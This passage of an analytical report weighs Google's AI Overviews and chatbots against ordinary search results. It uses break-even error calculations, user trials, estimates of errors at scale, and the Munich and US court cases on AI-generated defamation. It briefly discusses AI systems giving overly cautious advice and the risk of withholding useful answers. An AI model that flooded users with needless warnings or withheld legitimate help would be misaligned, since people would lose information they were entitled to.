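| Break-even error rate | 3% | 51% | 26% |
| Right overall if 9% of answers are wrong | 86.7% | 85.8% | 84% |

The helpful video assistant also made mistakes. Between 84% and 96% of its replies about long videos were right, depending on the group and the round. The 12 points that people gained from it were measured with these ordinary errors included, so they are a net benefit.

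In the bottom row, where the error rate is 9%, about 85% of people end up right in all three cases. Whether that is good or bad depends on how well they would have done without AI. Car buyers could find the measurements on a web page, so the tool could add almost nothing. Even if 60% of them had spotted the wrong figure, the break-even rate would have been only 8.5%. The medical questions were much harder to answer from links, so a generated answer could help more.

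### How firm these figures are

The conclusion about cars depends on a 3-point difference that could easily be due to chance. The true figure for links could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%. At 83%, the break-even error rate would be 13%, so a tool with a 9% error rate would beat the links, but at 97%, no error rate would be low enough. The tool was also a 2023 model with no sources to check, so *w* would probably be higher for a current AI Overview.

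The medical conclusion depends on assuming that *r*, the share of people who reach the right answer after seeing a correct overview, is 90%. In the earlier experiment on featured snippets, people who saw a correct snippet reached 75% accuracy. Using that more cautious guess for *r* lowers the break-even error rate to 29%. An error rate of 9% would still be tolerable, as it would be for any *r* of at least 68%.

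But a 9% error rate may be too low for medical questions. Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the clear generated answers from Chinese search engines were wrong, on questions that were mostly about health. With that error rate and an *r* of 75%, about 67% of people would be right, practically the same as with links.

The formula leaves out generated answers that don't give a clear yes or no. If people who get an unclear answer turn to the links, they do as well as anyone else using links, so only the error rate among clear answers affects whether generated answers or links are better. If they give up, they have no answer, but they haven't been misled.

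Errors may also cluster on certain questions, in which case an average error rate doesn't show where they do the most harm. In the medical experiment, nearly everyone answered the melatonin question correctly with links alone, so a correct overview could improve the results very little.

The correct answer to the other two questions, on antioxidants and traction, is "no", and Liu and colleagues found that more than 40% of clear generated answers to such questions were wrong. On average, about 52% of people with links got these two right, compared with about 22% of those with the wrong overview. Because people with links did so badly, generated answers would still come out ahead if 40% of overviews were wrong, by about 11 points with an *r* of 90% but only 2 points with an *r* of 75%.

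### What people know at the end

A trial can avoid these assumptions by giving people a real tool, with whatever errors it makes, and testing what they know afterwards. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial compared 1,147 people in the UK who used either a search engine or a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral).

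Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. It improved their ability to separate true from false by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the difference between the two tools was 0.02. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on the two topics, and search users spent 19.8.

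The estimate of 0.02 has a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues take this as support for chatbots and search being equivalent, because the range covers every difference they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. But to show equivalence, the range would have to fit inside that band, and it is more than twice as wide. Chatbot users could have learned anywhere from about a third less to about 50% more than people using search. The trial does make it unlikely that chatbots left people worse informed than if they had done no research.

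A further 1,711 people used GPT-4o, and some of them got a version instructed to persuade them or to support whatever they already believed. Neither instruction changed how well people separated true statements from false ones. In another experiment, one-sided AI summaries did change people's attitudes to raw milk and fluoride, but those summaries were about less familiar subjects and left out half of the evidence on the page.

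In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". The evidence supports this for short sessions on four much-debated issues. The search group was meant to represent search without AI, and the trial didn't include the newest chatbots, which can search the web. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when people read an AI Overview and stop there.

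Chatbots may do better with a reliable source to draw on. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters BallotBot, a chatbot built on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a digital voter guide. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. An open web search may not return pages as reliable as the official guide, so this result is closer to a best case.

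Results are less favourable to AI when people want to learn a subject rather than settle a question. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group added a term to each search to remove AI Overviews, so the study compared ChatGPT with links alone. On a final test worth 17 points, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group averaged 12.86.

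Only 35 of the 80 people who started the study finished it, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The paper gives a 6.9% probability of such a gap arising by chance, but this counts only gaps in Google's favour. Counting gaps in either direction roughly doubles the probability.

The clearest difference was on a question about reading a nutrition label. The share of the ChatGPT group who answered it correctly fell from 64% before the study to 57% afterwards, while the Google group's share rose from 62% to 95%. Some ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had seen no real labels. This result could have happened even if everything they read was correct, because reading an explanation of labels gives less practice than looking at several.

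PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes experiments on the same problem. In the first, 1,104 people had to advise a friend on planting a vegetable garden. Tests taken right after reading an answer, like those behind the break-even calculation, could miss that a reader's knowledge is shallower.

### When one error matters more than another

An accuracy score gives every wrong answer the same weight, however much harm it could do. In Oumi's test, an AI Overview gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986, which might lose someone a point in a quiz. In Agnoli's study, doctors warned against advice to wait too long between blood tests for a toxic drug, an error that could kill a patient.

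The table shows how a tool can make far fewer mistakes and still do more harm. All the figures are invented. The example has 99,000 trivia questions, where a mistake costs 10 cents, and 1,000 questions about drug doses, where a mistake costs $10,000.

| | Links | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on trivia | 19,800 (20%) | 7,920 (8%) |
| Wrong decisions on drug doses | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |
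| All wrong decisions | 19,850 | 8,000 |
| Total cost | $501,980 | $800,792 |

Severity changes how much each kind of question counts in the total. In this example, the 30 extra mistakes about doses outweigh the 11,880 mistakes that people avoid on trivia. Severity doesn't change the break-even rate for a single kind of question if a wrong decision does the same harm however someone reached it.

A German trial suggests that the opposite can also happen. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people each read one description of symptoms, written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

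ChatGPT's advice made no difference to average accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Ada's raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. Although ChatGPT's average barely moved, the share of people who recognised an emergency rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, while the share who recognised a problem they could treat at home fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. The rise in recognised emergencies could be due to chance. If it is real, ChatGPT's advice was probably worth having, because missing an emergency is usually much worse than seeing a doctor unnecessarily.

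Excessive caution can also do harm. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice to patients, cites research on clinical software showing that frequent alerts of little value lead to "alert fatigue". If a chatbot told everyone to see a doctor, people might ignore that advice when it was urgent.

### People who would not have searched

Some people who ask an AI would otherwise have guessed, asked a friend or done nothing, and the comparison so far has covered only those who would have used links. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. The poll doesn't show how many would have run an ordinary search instead.

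Including these people can reverse the conclusion about cars. Someone who picks one of two cars at random is right half the time, whereas the tool leaves 86.7% of people with the right car. The tool is therefore much better than guessing, although it is worse than links for people willing to use them. If more than about 13% of its users would otherwise have guessed, the tool leaves more people right overall than links would.

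In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people used ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. Those with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, and about as much as those with Google. The comparison with no help is the relevant one for someone who would never have opened Google.

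In health, the gain for such people is less certain. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that people without help chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time, while language models working alone did so 58% to 76% of the time. But in the German trial, advice from ChatGPT did not change people's average accuracy. Some people didn't follow good advice, and some of the advice may have been wrong.

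Having no answer also differs from guessing, because people who don't know may do nothing. Someone with back pain who has never looked up traction probably won't pay for it, but might after reading in an AI-generated answer that it works.

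## What happens when the same error reaches millions, and who must correct it?

A mistake in an AI Overview can mislead many of the people who ask Google the same question. The number misled depends partly on how often overviews appear, which published figures put at anywhere from 14% to 67% of American searches.

### How often an AI Overview appears

Google showed AI Overviews for 67% of the queries that Aral and colleagues ran in the United States in 2025, up from 42% for the same queries a year earlier. It showed them for only 13.7% of the queries that Xu and colleagues ran in spring 2026. The drop probably reflects the choice of queries rather than a sharp cutback by Google, because Xu and colleagues used trending searches, few of which were questions.

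Its rates of 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for everything else can average 13.7% only if about 8% of the queries were questions. About two-thirds of the queries in the older study were questions, and with that mix the same rates would average about 46%, which closes roughly three-fifths of the gap.

The rest may come from differences among the searches that weren't questions. In the seven countries that already had AI Overviews in 2024, Aral and colleagues got an overview in 2025 for 45% of queries phrased as statements but only 15% of searches for a particular website. Trending searches also tend to be about news and sport, and Xu and colleagues note that Google holds overviews back on rapidly changing subjects.

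Neither sample is a record of what people actually type. The browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen comes closer, and about 41% of searches in it triggered an overview.

Google can also change how often AI Overviews appear for a whole subject. They appeared for about 1% of the Covid queries that Aral and colleagues tried in 2024 and about 66% in 2025. The researchers link the change to President Trump's reversal of federal policy on online misinformation in January 2025. Their only evidence is the timing, and Google may have had other reasons. Overviews about Covid showed references half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects, so people had less to check them against.

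### Are there tens of millions of errors an hour?

The Star reported that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from Google's 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Oumi found that 9% of the overviews in its February test were wrong, and 9% of 571 million is about 51 million.

That assumes an overview appears on every search, so the table adjusts for how often one does. Its last column shows the result if the error rate for ordinary searches were 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

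| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong at 9% | Wrong at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million | 17 million |
| 67% (Aral and colleagues) | 382 million | 34 million | 11 million |
| 41% (browser experiment) | 234 million | 21 million | 7 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 78 million | 7 million | 2 million |

With Oumi's error rate, the total is therefore between 7 million and 34 million an hour. These figures apply American rates to the whole world. In most countries that had AI Overviews in 2025, they appeared for 55% to 70% of Aral's queries, much as in the United States, but France and Turkey had none.

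The true error rate could be lower or higher than 9%, because ordinary searches may be easier or harder than Oumi's test questions. Nobody outside Google has the data to calculate it.

Even a correct total wouldn't show that generated answers are the greater risk. If the first clear link were wrong for 9% of all searches, the same multiplication would give 51 million wrong links an hour. Liu and colleagues found that ranked results and generated answers were wrong at about the same rate on Chinese search engines, so such a large number mostly reflects how much people use Google.

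### Errors that everyone shares

Two sources can mislead the same number of people on average but distribute their errors very differently. Suppose 1,000 gardeners want to know which weedkiller is safe for dogs. They could divide equally among ten websites, each with an independent 9% chance of being wrong, or all read the same AI-generated answer, with the same 9% chance of being wrong.

On average, 90 of the 1,000 gardeners are misled in either case. With the ten websites, there is a 61% chance that at least one is wrong, but practically no chance that all ten are. With the single answer, there is a 91% chance that nobody is misled and a 9% chance that all of them are.

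If each mistake does the same harm, the expected damage is the same whether the people misled share one error or believe different ones. A shared error does more damage when harm grows faster than the number of people misled. A company can probably survive if a tenth of its potential customers read that it is a fraud, but may not if nearly all of them do. Shared errors are also harder for readers to notice. Neighbours who have read the same wrong answer about the weedkiller will confirm each other's mistake, whereas if they had read different websites they might disagree and look again.

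Real search results fall between these two cases. In the click data that Epstein reprinted, the first two results received half of all clicks, so a wrong page at the top also misleads many people in the same way. Google orders those links for everyone, just as it writes the overviews. But the remaining clicks went to other pages, which may have had different information.

Generated answers probably further narrow the range of information people see. Aral and colleagues found that these answers had less variety in their text, and that they linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. This could spare people some bad pages, but it leaves fewer independent accounts that might contradict a shared mistake.

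An obscure page can still become the answer that everyone gets. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. The Star reports that a day later, Google ranked him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. Google replied that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make. That is probably true of hot dogs, and an error that nobody looks up does no harm. But an error can do harm even if few people look it up. The Oregon man accused of using AI Overviews to pose as a football player only needed the women he was allegedly deceiving to search for him.

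### Wording can change while the error stays

Google may write a new answer for each search, but the example of the gardeners assumes that they all read the same one. The Star points out that the same query can produce an accurate answer and then an inaccurate one seconds later.

A 9% error rate could therefore mean that Google always gets 9% of questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong 9% of the time. Asking each question once doesn't show which is true. If the same questions always fail, everyone who asks one of them gets a wrong answer, but a researcher can find the error and report it. If the errors are random, fewer of the people who ask any one of those questions are misled, and asking again would usually reveal a contradiction, but the error is harder to reproduce.

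The Munich case, in which AI Overviews confused two related publishers with disreputable companies, shows that an error can also persist through a change of wording. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" after one company's trading name, so users didn't have to think of the damaging query themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
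|---|---|
| 20 January | An overview states that the publisher is known for dubious business practices and links it with subscription traps |
| 26 January | A differently worded overview describes unexpected bills after phone calls |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers complain by letter and email. Google replies that it can't process the emailed complaint, so they use its online form |
| 10 February | The search produces an overview similar in its main points to the earlier ones |
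| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 28 May | The court orders Google to stop making most of the disputed claims |

Sometime before the ruling, the overviews changed again, and one now included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The false connection had remained through at least two rewordings before it was corrected, and the publishers could not know which version a customer had seen.

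### Correcting a page and correcting an answer

A wrong web page has an address and usually an owner. Someone it harms can save a copy, ask the owner to change it, and check later whether the owner did. This often fails, because owners may refuse or be impossible to trace, and other sites may have copied the claim. But everyone involved can still examine the same text.

Correcting the source would not have helped the Munich publishers, because Google cited a law firm's article that warned about another company and did not mention them. To prove that the AI overviews had appeared, which Google did not concede, the publishers relied on copies attached to emails and a printout of a results page.

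Google also argued that there was no risk of repetition because its system had since revised the text by machine learning. The judges disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and, by its own account, could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again. When an answer disappears, earlier readers also aren't told that it was wrong. The same is often true when a publisher corrects a web page, though some add a note about the change.

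The supplier of a generated answer has a large advantage because it can withdraw the answer for everybody at once. Google, for example, can stop showing an overview without anyone's permission. But if fifty websites copy a false claim, fifty owners have to remove it, or a search engine has to push fifty pages down its rankings.

How well a correction works depends on how many searches Google withdraws the wrong answer from. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health information, including normal ranges for liver blood tests that ignored a patient's age and sex. Google then removed the overviews for two of the searches, but the newspaper found that slightly different wording still brought up a summary. Removing the answer to one query leaves the error available to people who word the question differently. Google could instead withhold overviews on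 an entire subject, as it nearly did with Covid in 2024, but people would then lose the correct answers too.

### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

Courts have largely treated search engines as intermediaries that help people find pages written by others. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine must act on a page only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. The judges reasoned that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages could put search engines out of business.

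The Munich court decided that this protection does not extend to AI Overviews. The overviews about the publishers reworded and restructured the search results, beginning with "yes" and ending with advice for customers. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. As Vetrugno explains, German law distinguishes between directly causing a violation and only contributing to someone else's, and the court put Google in the first category.

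The judges also thought the reasons for the older protection were weaker for overviews. Google can't easily find out whether someone else's web page is true, but it can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. And because links already make the web usable, overviews are convenient but not necessary.

Google's lawyers argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker is still liable for a false statement that people could disprove, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside clears things up. They added that the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to check every link. The evidence on clicks supports the court, since most people who see an overview don't open any page.

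The judges also pointed out that the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the cited pages had never made the false statements. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to detect, leaving the people harmed without a remedy. This argument is persuasive for errors that a model makes while writing, but much less so for errors copied from a page, whose owner can be held responsible.

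### How far the ruling reaches

The judgment, an interim injunction from a regional court, forbids Google to repeat specific claims about two companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not award damages. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, including one about the claim that they worked with a debt collector, which they had not shown to be false. Connor reported in June that the ruling was not yet final. Google planned to appeal, and said in a statement to Xpert.Digital for *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors".

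Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result. In LG Berlin II (2026), a member of a perfume and cosmetics group objected to AI-generated texts about cheaper imitations of its perfumes. The court decided that Google was not using the group's trademarks in its own advertising. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the judges thought users would recognise the texts as information from other websites, and every statement linked to a matching search result.

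Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the two decisions as markedly different views of a search engine's role, while SKW Schwarz thinks they are not necessarily contradictory. The second reading fits the facts better, because the Berlin texts, unlike the Munich ones, stayed close to their sources, and because using a trademark is legally different from making a false accusation. If other courts make the same distinction, Google would be responsible for what its model adds but might keep some protection when it accurately summarizes a page that is wrong.

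Vetrugno sees a broader convergence, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. In 2025 the Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for AI Overviews under competition law. The other two cases concerned chatbots. In the Hamm case, summarised in CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a medical practice's chatbot falsely described its two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but the outcome may not settle much about search, because a business that misdescribes its own staff is in a different position from one that summarises other people's websites. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) gives another example involving a company's own business, in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a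 discount that the airline then refused to honour.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that nobody can make AI answers completely reliable, and suggests that Google might remove AI Overviews in Germany if a higher court upholds the ruling. The judgment may demand less than complete reliability. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained anyway, but they refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this refusal could matter more to search engines than whose statement an overview is.

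Checking a disputed overview against its sources is manageable for a single complaint. That check would have caught the false connection in Munich and the false claim about Wolf River Electric, but it would not catch an error copied from a source.

Grünecker warns that liability could also make Google too cautious. The easiest way to avoid such lawsuits is to show no overview when someone searches for a company's name with the word "scam". That would protect honest companies from invented accusations, but people dealing with a real fraud would have to find the warnings themselves.

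Most wrong answers would be unaffected in any case. The Munich publishers could sue because the overviews damaged their reputation. A wrong opening date for a museum damages nobody's reputation, and neither does bad advice about a weedkiller, unless it defames the manufacturer. A gardener who followed the advice would need some other legal claim, and would first have to find out that the answer was wrong.

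### Comparable cases in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) also shields online services from most liability for information that someone else provides. This covers ordinary links to other people's pages, but it is less clear that it covers a sentence written by a search engine's own model, particularly one that no source contains. Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google raises this question on facts much like those in the Munich case.

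In an earlier American case, decided in May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the answer.

The Munich judges, by contrast, found nothing in the overviews to suggest that they might be unreliable. The Star reports that the fine print under AI Overviews says that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check. That warning might help Google in court under the Georgia judge's reasoning, but general warnings like it do little to change how much people trust an answer.
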